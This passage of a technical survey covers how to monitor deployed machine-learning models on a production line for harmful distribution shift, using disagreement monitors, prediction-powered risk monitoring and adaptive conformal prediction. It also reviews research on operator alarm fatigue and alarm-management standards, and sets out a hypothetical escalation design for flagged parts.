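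All of this evidence comes from simulations, which also showed that an accurate monitor can lead to worse results if it measures the wrong kind of error. When software used the hidden pilots to choose between the network and the conventional method, the estimates were slightly better than with the conventional method alone. But 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode, compared with 16% to 17% for the conventional method. The network's errors were smaller but lay mostly in the direction that matters for decoding. A plant could make a similar mistake by choosing the inspection model with the fewest errors overall, if that model passes more dented parts as good.

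Few factories have anything like pilots, the known signals sent with every radio transmission over the same channel as the data. An inspector could run a tray of reference parts with known defects past the camera every hour. This would test the camera, the lamp and the model, but it would not show whether the model still works after a new delivery of material, a new kind of defect or a tighter specification. Forecasting models are easier to check. If a model predicts an oven's temperature ten minutes ahead, operators can compare the prediction with the measured temperature ten minutes later.

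### Disagreement among plausible models

If no true answers are available, another approach is to compare the predictions of several models that fit the training data equally well. Where their predictions differ, the training data don't fully determine the answer, and at least one model is wrong. More disagreement than usual on a new batch is therefore a reason to suspect more errors.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in four steps:

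1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the raw scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction is the one the plant uses.
2. Take a batch of familiar inputs that were not in the training set. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the distributions, and record the largest share of the batch on which any of them disagrees with the average prediction.
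3. Repeat this for many familiar batches, and set the limit at, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded shares.
4. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its largest disagreement reaches the limit.

Suppose the limit is 14%. If one alternative set of predictions differs from the average prediction on 11 of 50 new parts, the disagreement is 22% and the monitor raises an alarm. Steps 2 to 4 need no labels, and the monitor does not need the training data once it is running.

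Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M at a 10% false alarm rate on three public data sets with shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and more training during monitoring, and with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Share of harmful shifts detected | D3M, batches of 10 | D3M, batches of 50 | Detectron, batches of 50 | Old-or-new classifier, batches of 50 |
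|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Small photographs, new collection | 40% | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images, different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M was never far below the best method on the two image data sets, but its results on the heart data varied widely. Across ten runs with batches of 20, it detected an average of 25% of the shifts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

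All three shifts in the table are harmful, so the results do not show whether D3M also raises alarms for harmless ones. Hospital records provide some evidence that it rarely does. A model trained on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days performed about the same in later years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than several of the other methods. When Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance fell and D3M detected the change.

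D3M's theory assumes that the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same, so D3M would miss the tighter specification, like every other label-free monitor. The guarantees apply only to an idealised version for two labels, which searches all models that fit the training data well enough. The practical version samples from one network's last layer and may miss the models that disagree most.

Even the idealised version can fail if the original model is poor. The alternative models may then disagree as much on familiar data as on new data, and the monitor detects harmful changes in the data little more often than it raises false alarms. The false alarms also need attention. If a line makes 2,000 parts per work shift and the monitor checks them in batches of 50, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about four false alarms per work shift.

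### Combining a few labels with a second model

A small number of true labels makes it possible to detect changes in P(Y | X). *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few cases that have true labels with many labelled only by a second model. The method estimates the current error, then checks whether it is too high.

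Suppose a second, larger model labels 1,500 recent images from the inspection line. The deployed model disagrees with it on 90 of them, which suggests an error rate of 6%. But the second model makes mistakes too. People therefore check another 100 images, chosen at random. The deployed model is wrong on nine of these according to the true labels, but on only five according to the second model. The second model's labels therefore understate the error by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

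6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, whatever the quality of the second model. The 1,500 extra images also make the estimate more precise than one based on the 100 checked images alone, provided the second model labels them well. Because poor labels can add noise, the software uses earlier results to adjust how much weight it gives the second model's labels.

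The monitor averages these estimates over the time since it started and computes a lower confidence bound on the average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the model's original error by more than a set tolerance. The limit on the probability of at least one false alarm holds for the entire period, however often the plant checks the monitor and however the data change. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most of their experiments, which is high.

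In one experiment, a classifier received increasingly noisy images, with one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. Its average error passed the tolerance at step 600. A method that used both the labelled and unlabelled images raised an alarm about 160 steps later, a useful but modest improvement on the 200 steps taken by a method that used only the labelled images. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

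The gain depends on the strength of the second model, which does the labelling. In a test on a question-answering language model, the average error exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

On the inspection line, labelling one part in 16 would mean checking 125 parts a shift, or about two hours of work at a minute each. The parts have to be a random sample of current production, so checking only the parts that the model escalates would not be enough. A delay of 160 steps would correspond to 2,560 parts, more than a full shift's production.

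Averaging since the start also makes the monitor slower over time. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the error suddenly rises by 6. If this happens after 2,000 steps, the average error takes another 1,000 steps to rise by 2 points, even if the monitor measures the error exactly. If it happens after 20,000 steps, the average takes another 10,000. A plant could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

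### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

If labels arrive regularly and retraining takes few resources, the plant may not need to detect harmful shifts. Both conditions held in the study by Gao and colleagues, where the recommended schedule of retraining every five batches did better than retraining less often or not at all.

In one comparison using the latest 100 batches as training data, this schedule reduced out-of-range predictions by about 80%, while retraining every 100 batches helped only slightly. The wider benchmark showed smaller gains. The number of predictions that missed by more than half the distance between the control limits was 25% to 30% lower after the supplier moved production and 10% to 15% lower during the gradual drift. Coverage of the 90% prediction intervals also moved closer to 90% with more frequent retraining.

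The supplier's move helps explain why the retraining schedule matters. A model retrained every 100 batches could run for more than six months before its training data included any material from the new site, compared with about ten days for a model retrained every five batches.

The benchmark compared fixed schedules, so its results don't show whether a plant would do better by retraining after a drift alarm. But an alarm would have to come very early to improve on a five-batch schedule. If a monitor needed 20 batches to detect drift, a plant on that schedule would already have updated its model four times. The plant also knows when it changes supplier and can retrain as soon as it has measured some of the new supplier's batches.

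Drift alarms make more sense where labels are expensive or each new model needs approval, as in regulated factories where a correction can take months. Even there, an alarm is a better reason to label a sample of the new data than to retrain immediately, because the shift may be harmless and the old labels may no longer apply.

An update can also make a model worse. Darabi and colleagues let their radio network continue training on its own pilots, without access to the true channel. After 200 training steps, its error was 1.2 to 5.4 times as high as before. Their safeguard compared each update with the existing model on newly hidden pilots and rejected 91 of 147 updates. A factory could apply the same safeguard by testing a retrained model on recent labelled parts that it has not trained on.

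### Weighting calibration cases after a known change

A shift can also lower the coverage of prediction sets, as it did in the hydraulic study when the rig had not yet settled. If operators know how the inputs have changed, they can restore coverage without retraining the model by giving some calibration cases more weight than others. Hullman and colleagues cite several methods for this. Tibshirani and colleagues published the basic version, for covariate shift, in 2019.

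Suppose 80 of 100 calibration parts were product A and 20 were product B. The prediction sets contain the true label for 94% of A and 74% of B, which gives an overall coverage of 90%. The plant then switches to making equal numbers of each, and coverage falls to 84%. Weighting corrects for the new mix in three steps:

1. Give each calibration part a weight equal to its product's current share divided by its share in the calibration set. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B.
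2. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order.
3. Set the threshold at the first score where the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new part itself.

The calibration weights here add up to 100. A new part of product B brings the total to 102.5, so the threshold is the score at which the running sum of weights reaches 92.25. If all weights were equal, this would be the ordinary conformal method.

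Uneven weights make the threshold less precise. By the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), these 100 parts count as about 64 equally weighted ones. If only one of the 100 calibration parts were product B, its weight would be 50, and so would the weight of each new part of product B. The calibration weights could then never reach 90% of the total of 150, so the prediction set for every new part of product B would have to include all four labels.

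If the plant has enough labelled parts of each product, a separate threshold for each would be simpler and not require knowing the new mix. Weighting is more useful for gradual changes, such as in brightness. The plant then has to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones, and errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Weighting cannot help with images unlike any in the calibration set, or with a tighter specification.

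### Adjusting the error rate after each label

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no knowledge of how the data have changed. It keeps a working error rate, which it uses in place of α to build each prediction set. When the true label arrives, the software updates the rate:

new rate = old rate + step × (target error rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 if it contained it. With a 10% target and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so the rate settles where about one set in ten misses.

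A short calculation gives a guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1. Once it reaches zero or less, the sets contain every label and cannot miss, so it can never fall below −0.009. Its total change after T parts is 0.01 × (0.1T − number of misses), and this must be at least −0.109. Therefore

number of misses ≤ 0.1T + 10.9.

In a work shift of 2,000 parts, there can be at most 210 misses however the data change, but this limit applies only to the total. A method that produced nine sets with every label and then one empty set would also have 90% coverage, and its sets would be useless.

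A larger step adapts faster but makes set sizes vary more. At a step of 0.01, about 11 misses in a row lower the working rate from 10% to zero.

### What late labels do

The calculation assumes that each label arrives before the next part. If labels arrive one shift, or 2,000 parts, late, the method cannot respond to a camera fault for a whole shift. If the fault raises the share of sets that miss the true label from 10% to 30%, about 600 sets miss it during that shift instead of 200.

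When the labels from that shift start to arrive, each one lowers the working rate by an average of 0.002. The rate reaches zero after about 50 labels, and from then on every set contains all four possible labels. But the next 1,950 labels also come from parts that went through before the adjustment, so the rate keeps falling, to about −3.9.

Each hit from a full set, meaning one that contains every label, then raises the rate by only 0.001. In total, nearly three shifts of parts get full sets, and a rule that escalates such sets would send all of those parts to the operator. The rate then overshoots because hits from the full sets keep arriving for another shift. They push it above 1, and the sets become empty.

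A smaller step would avoid these swings. With a step of 0.0001, the same 2,000 late labels would lower the rate by only 0.04, but the guarantee would allow about 1,000 more misses than the target, even if labels arrived immediately. The plant could instead keep the rate within fixed limits, but the guarantee on total misses calculated above would then no longer hold.

The method therefore suits forecasts whose true values arrive soon, such as next week's demand. On the inspection line, it would need prompt labels for all parts or for a random sample. If only escalated parts had labels, the working rate would adjust to the hardest cases.

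### Calibrating on whole runs

Each successive reading from a machine resembles the last. Suppose a robot arm takes one minute to load a part, with ten sensor readings a second. If engineers calibrate on all 600 readings from one run, they still have only one example of how a run can go. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate per reading would also produce an average of six false alarms per normal run.

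Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors for robots that look for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress during a task. To limit false alarms over a whole task, engineers can treat each complete run as one case, much as the hydraulic study treated each block of ten cycles:

1. Record 99 normal runs and compute an anomaly score for every reading.
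2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as any reading in a new run exceeds it.

If a new normal run is exchangeable with the 99 others, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off any alarm. The readings within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the proof uses only the rank of each run's highest score.

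The 99 runs contain 59,400 readings but count as only 99 calibration cases. The threshold is also higher than one set for single readings, so the monitor will miss more small faults. If some parts of a run are always noisier, such as when the arm starts to move, engineers can first divide each score by its typical size at that point, estimated from other runs. They should also calibrate on runs of the same length, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

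A 5% false-alarm rate per run may still be too high, because a robot that loads 480 parts in a shift would raise about 24 false alarms. With 99 calibration runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1%, or about five false alarms a shift.

Runs can also depend on one another. If the gripper wears a little with each part it handles, today's runs will differ from those recorded last month. The radio study has a similar limitation, because most of its simulations used a new phone for every window, while a real phone stays connected for many windows in a row. A production line that never stops has no natural runs. Its engineers could divide the data into shifts, but neighbouring shifts often resemble one another.

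## How operators respond to alerts that are often wrong

Most OOD flags on the hypothetical production line would be false alarms, and each one interrupts the operator's other work. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem, largely determines whether the operator keeps checking flagged parts.

### How often an alert is right

The PPV depends on the share of parts with a real problem (b), the share of those parts that the detector flags (the hit rate, h) and the false alarm rate (f). Bayes' rule combines them:

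PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 parts in a shift have a real problem, and the detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 18 of the 20 problem parts and 99 of the 1,980 normal ones. Only 18 of the 117 flags are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 15%.

If the false alarm rate were 1% and the hit rate stayed the same, the detector would raise about 38 flags, with a PPV of 48%. But raising the threshold to reach that rate would also lower the hit rate, because some real problems score between the old threshold and the new one. If the scores of normal and problem parts follow bell curves of equal width, the hit rate would drop to about 73%. The detector would then raise about 34 flags, with a PPV of 42%, and miss five or six problems a shift instead of two.

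The PPV can also change while the detector stays the same. At the 5% false alarm rate, it would be 67% if a worn gripper damaged 200 parts, and 8% if only 10 parts had a problem. Alerts therefore become less likely to be right as a plant improves its process.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance on it, which means not acting when no alert sounds. An operator on the line who complies takes each flagged part off the belt, while one who relies on the detector leaves the unflagged parts alone and gets on with other work.

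In theory, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged parts that have no problem. At the 5% false alarm rate, the detector leaves 1,883 parts unflagged and 2 of them have a problem, so the NPV is 99.9% and the operator has good reason to rely on the detector when it doesn't flag a part.

The flags are worth checking even though only 15% of them are right. At the earlier costs of 2 for a review and 50 for passing a bad part, a check by a perfect reviewer is worthwhile whenever more than 4% of flags are right. The operator should check all 117 flagged parts, which would take about two hours of the shift at a minute each.

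### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms often respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students performed a demanding motor task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

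Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while one who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. An operator on the line who checked a random 15% of the flags would look at 18 parts and find about 3 of the 18 real problems, which would save 198 in reviews but cost about 760 in missed problems.

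People can also respond too much. In the experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. Uninformative warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. A coloured frame around the part's image might therefore influence an operator more than a separate light would, whether or not the flag is right.

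In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly participants responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants received bonuses and penalties based on their tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that were correct, was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, responses tended to be either fast or slow, with few of medium speed. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, place the change between a PPV of 39%, at which most responses were still quick, and a PPV of 25%.

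The strategies that Getty and colleagues observed were close to optimal for the payments on offer, so a slow response to an unreliable alarm can be a reasonable reaction to incentives. Operators might respond slowly for the same reason at a plant that rewards them for output but not for catching defects.

### When people can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a monitor that showed a green or red light for each. Participants had five seconds to let a container through or send it for rework, and also had to do mental arithmetic. The monitor always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied how common bad containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each group's alarms were true.

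| People | Could they check an alarm? | Typical response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | Acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked nearly every alarm |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 60 | Yes, but with an additional task to do | Ignored most alarms |

In the experiment without checks, 35 people worked with alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen of them ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms made sense when most were false, because people lost the same number of points for either kind of error and ignoring an alarm left more time for arithmetic.

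The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could look up the true state of a container. When only 10% of alarms were true, people made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When 90% were true, they made the right decision on 87%, because they accepted many alarms without checking. The checks took time away from the arithmetic. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, participants completed an average of 61 problems, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

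Nearly doubling the time needed to check an alarm reduced checking only slightly. Adding a task to increase the workload had more effect, at least when alarms were very unreliable. With the additional task and a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) of 10%, 3 of the 12 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response.

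These results are encouraging for OOD flags, because the operator can check a flag by looking at the part. But on the invented line this check takes a minute and can give the wrong answer, while the information in the experiments was always correct. A drift alarm is much harder to check, because the model owner first has to get a sample labelled.

People's stated trust in an alarm may not predict whether they act on it. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) analysed data from 56 people who appear to be the same participants as in the experiment without checks. The PPV they perceived predicted how often they responded, and their stated trust did not improve the prediction. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, although people responded even less often to alarms with a lower PPV. They also overestimated the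 lowest PPV and underestimated the two highest.

### False alarms can reduce reliance too

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would affect only compliance and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

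False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. People whose alarm gave false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with a perfect alarm. Misses did not have this effect, and people whose alarm missed some events responded in an average of 0.37 seconds.

The evidence on reliance comes from how well people controlled the ball before any failure or alarm in a trial. An alarm that catches every failure lets people ignore the gauge until it sounds, but the group with false alarms probably kept watching the gauge even when the alarm was silent. This would explain why their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses (not a statistically significant difference) and at most 131 for each of the other two groups. The group with false alarms was also worse at detecting failures than people who had no alarm.

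Each group had only about eight people. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms, compared with 8 for the group with misses. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the tracking.

Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance on the green light. Participants relied on it most in the group where 90% of alarms were false, because there the green light was right 98% of the time. However, in this design alarms were right less often whenever the green light was right more often, so the effect of the green light's accuracy could have hidden a smaller effect of false alarms. They cite other studies on both sides. Responding to alarms and relying on the green light are probably related but distinct, and a plant should not assume that false alarms leave reliance unchanged.

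Some extra false alarms can be worth accepting if they prevent misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. For every 80 aircraft, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in one experiment, and missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms in the other. The pilots whose alert gave more false alarms but missed fewer conflicts detected conflicts more accurately and had a lower tracking error (245 compared with 274).

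Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much. In the experiment with more false alarms, about 70% of the alerts were still true, and they warn against extending the result to systems where well under half of alerts are true. The invented line, where 15% of alerts are true, is far below the range they tested.

### Alerts with more than one level

A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, also indicates how likely the problem is to be real. On the inspection line, the detector could use both of the thresholds from the earlier calculation. Parts above the higher threshold would get a red flag and those between the two an amber one:

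| Flag | Parts per shift | Real problems | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 34 | 14.5 | 42% |
| Amber | 83 | 3.5 | 4% |

With a single flag, operators can't see this difference. They should check red parts first, and amber parts are barely worth checking. An operator who checked only the red parts would still find four fifths of the 18 problems the detector catches, while one who checked 34 of the 117 flagged parts at random would find only about 5.

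Experiments with graded alerts have had mixed results. Wickens and Colcombe describe a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alerts improved performance on the monitored task when people also had a difficult tracking task. In a 2002 study by St. John and Manes, graded alerts made a visual search more accurate, but participants had no other task. Manzey and colleagues cite later work in which graded alerts improved decisions when people had no other information to check.

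In their own experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle alert level. In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, graded alerts raised the tracking error from 265 to 282, mainly when the alerts were visual. Pilots responded to conflicts faster with graded alerts when tracking was easy, but more slowly when it was hard.

The alert counts suggest this was because the highest-level alert was only about as reliable as the ordinary one, with a PPV of 81% versus 78% in one experiment and 71% versus 72% in the other. About half of the middle-level alerts were true. Pilots therefore had an additional signal to interpret but learned little from it. Red and amber flags with PPVs of 42% and 4% would give an operator much more to act on, although these figures depend on the assumed bell curves.

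### From students to control rooms

The laboratory tasks differ from industrial work in ways that could make real operators respond either more or less often than the participants did. Manzey and colleagues point out that their participants responded to an alarm with a single click, while a real response often takes much more work, which could make operators less willing to respond. They also paid participants as if misses and false alarms were equally bad, but in a real plant a miss usually does more harm, which is a reason to respond more often. Rules also affect how operators respond. Airline pilots normally have to follow collision-avoidance alerts, and most chemical control rooms require a response to every alarm.

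Air traffic control provides some field evidence. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 alerts at five facilities. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. They often acted before the alert sounded.

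This fits the experiments in which participants could check the alerts, since controllers can see the traffic themselves. But a comparison of five facilities could miss a moderate effect, and a false alert rate of 47% is well below the 85% on the invented line.

Other estimates for air traffic control are mostly higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary for flights between airports. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The estimates rest partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they cannot show how often controllers ignored an alert that mattered.

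In an extreme case from West Africa, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, a PPV of 0.6% (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 2024). The paper warns that controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that sound the same as the false alerts.

Hospital data also show many poor responses to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before the introduction of an alarm-management manual and 47% afterwards. The rest included delayed responses and alarms silenced without investigation. False alarms may have contributed, but so may the nurses' workload, and the data do not isolate the cause.

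Alerts from learned models can easily have a PPV in the range where students ignored many of the alarms they could not check. The runway monitors described earlier had PPVs of 21% to 38%, and the radio network's drift monitors would have had PPVs of 12% to 16% if one window in ten were harmful.

Operators may perceive an even lower PPV, because they may count a flag as a false alarm when it correctly identifies an unfamiliar part but the part is good and the model has labelled it correctly. An operator who stops checking flags also can't notice that engineers have since improved the detector.

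In the factory inspection trial described earlier, operators looked at the component much less often, which may mean they were relying on the model. That is an advantage only if the system misses very few defects.

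## Designing alerts and escalation routes

Chemical plants and refineries struggled with excessive alarms long before factories used machine learning, and their standards are a useful starting point for alerts from a model. The main ones are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Both define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response.

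exida's *Alarm Management* explains that the definition of an alarm excludes messages meant for an engineer or manager, signals of a normal condition (such as a closed valve), and signals that need no prompt response. For a signal to count as an alarm, the plant must also have defined the response in advance.

### Which outputs are alarms

| Output | For the operator? | Abnormal condition? | Prompt response needed? | Where it belongs |
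|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Yes | No | Yes | Review queue |
| Prediction set with several labels or none | Yes | No | Yes | Review queue |
| OOD flag on one part | Yes | Yes, if the flag is right | Yes | Alarm with a defined response |
| Drift report | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Ticket for the model owner |

Doubtful parts need a decision before they leave the line, but they are routine, so they belong in a silent queue that the operator works through. *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide EEMUA 191, likewise treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

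Most drift reports don't warrant an immediate alert to the operator, because they are for the model owner and the response takes days or weeks. But if a camera's images suddenly turn almost black, the operator needs to know within a minute. A brightness limit checked on each image can trigger that alarm before the drift report is ready.

### How many alarms one person can handle

The published limits count alarms per operator in ten-minute periods. Two summaries of the standards, the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) and VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, give different figures:

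| Measure | IChemE: target | IChemE: poor | VanCamp: target | VanCamp: action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | Above 2 | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Above 20 | 10 or fewer | Above 10 |
| Share of time in a flood | Below 1% | Above 2.5% | Below 1% | Above 5% |

VanCamp and the IChemE Safety Centre both define an alarm flood as starting when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five. They differ on the normal rate. An average of two alarms per ten minutes is within VanCamp's target, but the IChemE Safety Centre rates it as sub-optimal.

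Both summaries draw on older editions. IEC's current standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made only minor technical changes, based on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA 191 was revised more thoroughly in 2024. A plant that writes a limit into a contract or safety case should take it from these newer editions.

On the invented inspection line, 117 flags in an eight-hour shift come to 2.4 per ten minutes, or about 15 an hour. That is poor on the IChemE scale and between VanCamp's target and action limit. With the higher threshold from the earlier example, the line would have 34 red flags a shift, or 0.7 per ten minutes, which is within both targets. But the operator would no longer get an alarm for the 83 amber flags, which include 3.5 real problems. The amber-flagged parts could go into the review queue with the lowest priority.

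The limits don't transfer exactly. The IChemE Safety Centre bases its target on an operator who needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover, whereas a part takes one minute to check. The Centre advises plants without a large central control room to adjust the figures. VanCamp notes that the limits rest largely on the experience of the companies that wrote the standards, and that more research on operators is needed.

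The limits show why reviews should not sound an alarm. The earlier audit sent 370 doubtful parts a shift to the operator. If these and the 117 flagged parts all sounded alarms, with no overlap between the two groups, the operator would get about ten alarms every ten minutes, which is close to a continuous alarm flood.

### Engineers also ignore alerts

Sending drift alerts to the model owner does not help if the owner ignores them. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), 18 engineers described how they run models in areas such as finance, advertising and autonomous vehicles. When discussing data errors, they complained most often about alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. Many teams monitored every input and output column separately, which multiplies false alarms in the way described for drift tests.

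The engineers responded to alerts much as operators do. Some teams silenced them and risked missing real drops in performance. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in several years that had justified getting up at night. At another company, new staff dreaded their turn on call so much that they first shadowed a colleague. None of the 18 engineers reported finding settings that caught real problems without too many false alarms.

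They worried less about slow drift than about missing or corrupted data, because frequent retraining took care of the drift. This is a reason to prioritize checks for broken data over drift statistics, at least where labels arrive quickly enough for retraining.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that security analysts cope with alert fatigue by suppressing whole classes of alerts or reading only those marked severe. At one large site, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Many researchers have proposed AI filters for such alerts, but few of the survey's 87 core studies tested them in real operations.

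Alarm overload also affects ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) describes a Lloyd's Register study of 11 vessels and more than 40 million alarm-related events. Fewer than half of the vessels met a benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, which is far looser than the limits in the table. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them, and some physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

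The most practical remedy, from the same study, is to fix the causes of the most frequent alarms. On one cruise ship, the number of alarms fell by almost half in six months after engineers replaced faulty sensors, corrected valve installations and tuned existing systems. Across the study, fixing the ten most frequent alarms could have removed nearly 40% of the load. A model owner can start by listing the alerts that sounded most often last month and the action that followed each one. One company in the interview study had built a tool for this, which might show that an alert had sounded 1,000 times and that engineers had ignored it 45% of the time.

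### One escalation in full

The following hypothetical design covers a red flag on a single part. It assumes that the part takes four minutes to travel from the camera to the packing station, where a gate can push it into a holding tray.

| Element | Design |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The OOD score exceeds the higher threshold |
| Message | "Part 1204, camera B: this image is unlike the training images. Check the part for damage or a wrong product." |
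| Evidence | The photograph, the most similar training image, and the number of recent flags from camera B |
| Permitted actions | Pass, scrap with a defect label, "none of these", or stop the belt |
| Time limit | Start the check within three minutes |
| Default | The gate diverts the part to the holding tray |
| Record | Score, threshold, model version, screen contents, decision, response time, and whether the default applied |

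The message gives a reason and an action, and leaves out the score. "None of these" sends the part to a quality engineer.

The time limit is three minutes because the part reaches the gate after four minutes and a check takes one. Red flags also have to go ahead of routine reviews. When the line escalates 20% of parts, the average wait in the queue is five minutes, so a red flag handled in order would usually miss the limit.

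When nobody is free to check a flagged part, the best default depends on how often the flag is right. A red part is a real problem 42% of the time, so at the earlier costs, letting it through would cost 0.42 × 50 = 21 on average, while holding it for a later check costs about 2. An amber part is a real problem only about 4% of the time, so letting it through would also cost about 2, and the plant can reasonably do so. During a 30-minute break, about two red parts would end up in the tray.

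The record has to distinguish flagged parts that the operator checked and found good from those that nobody checked. Neither kind gets a defect report, but only the check is evidence that the flag was false.

### Repeated alerts

Ideally, one event produces one alarm. But if oil splashed on camera B's lens and made every image look unfamiliar, the operator would get a new alarm for each part. VanCamp describes the equivalent in a chemical plant, where one failed pump sets off separate alarms for the pump, the low flow and the low pressure.

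The software could therefore merge red flags once five come from the same camera within ten minutes, and display "Camera B: five unfamiliar images in ten minutes. Check the lens and lamp." Even if all 34 red flags in a shift came from one camera, random timing would put five or more in the same ten-minute period only about once in 25 shifts. The software should merge only the messages. Each part still needs a check or a place in the tray, because one of the parts with oily images may be cracked.

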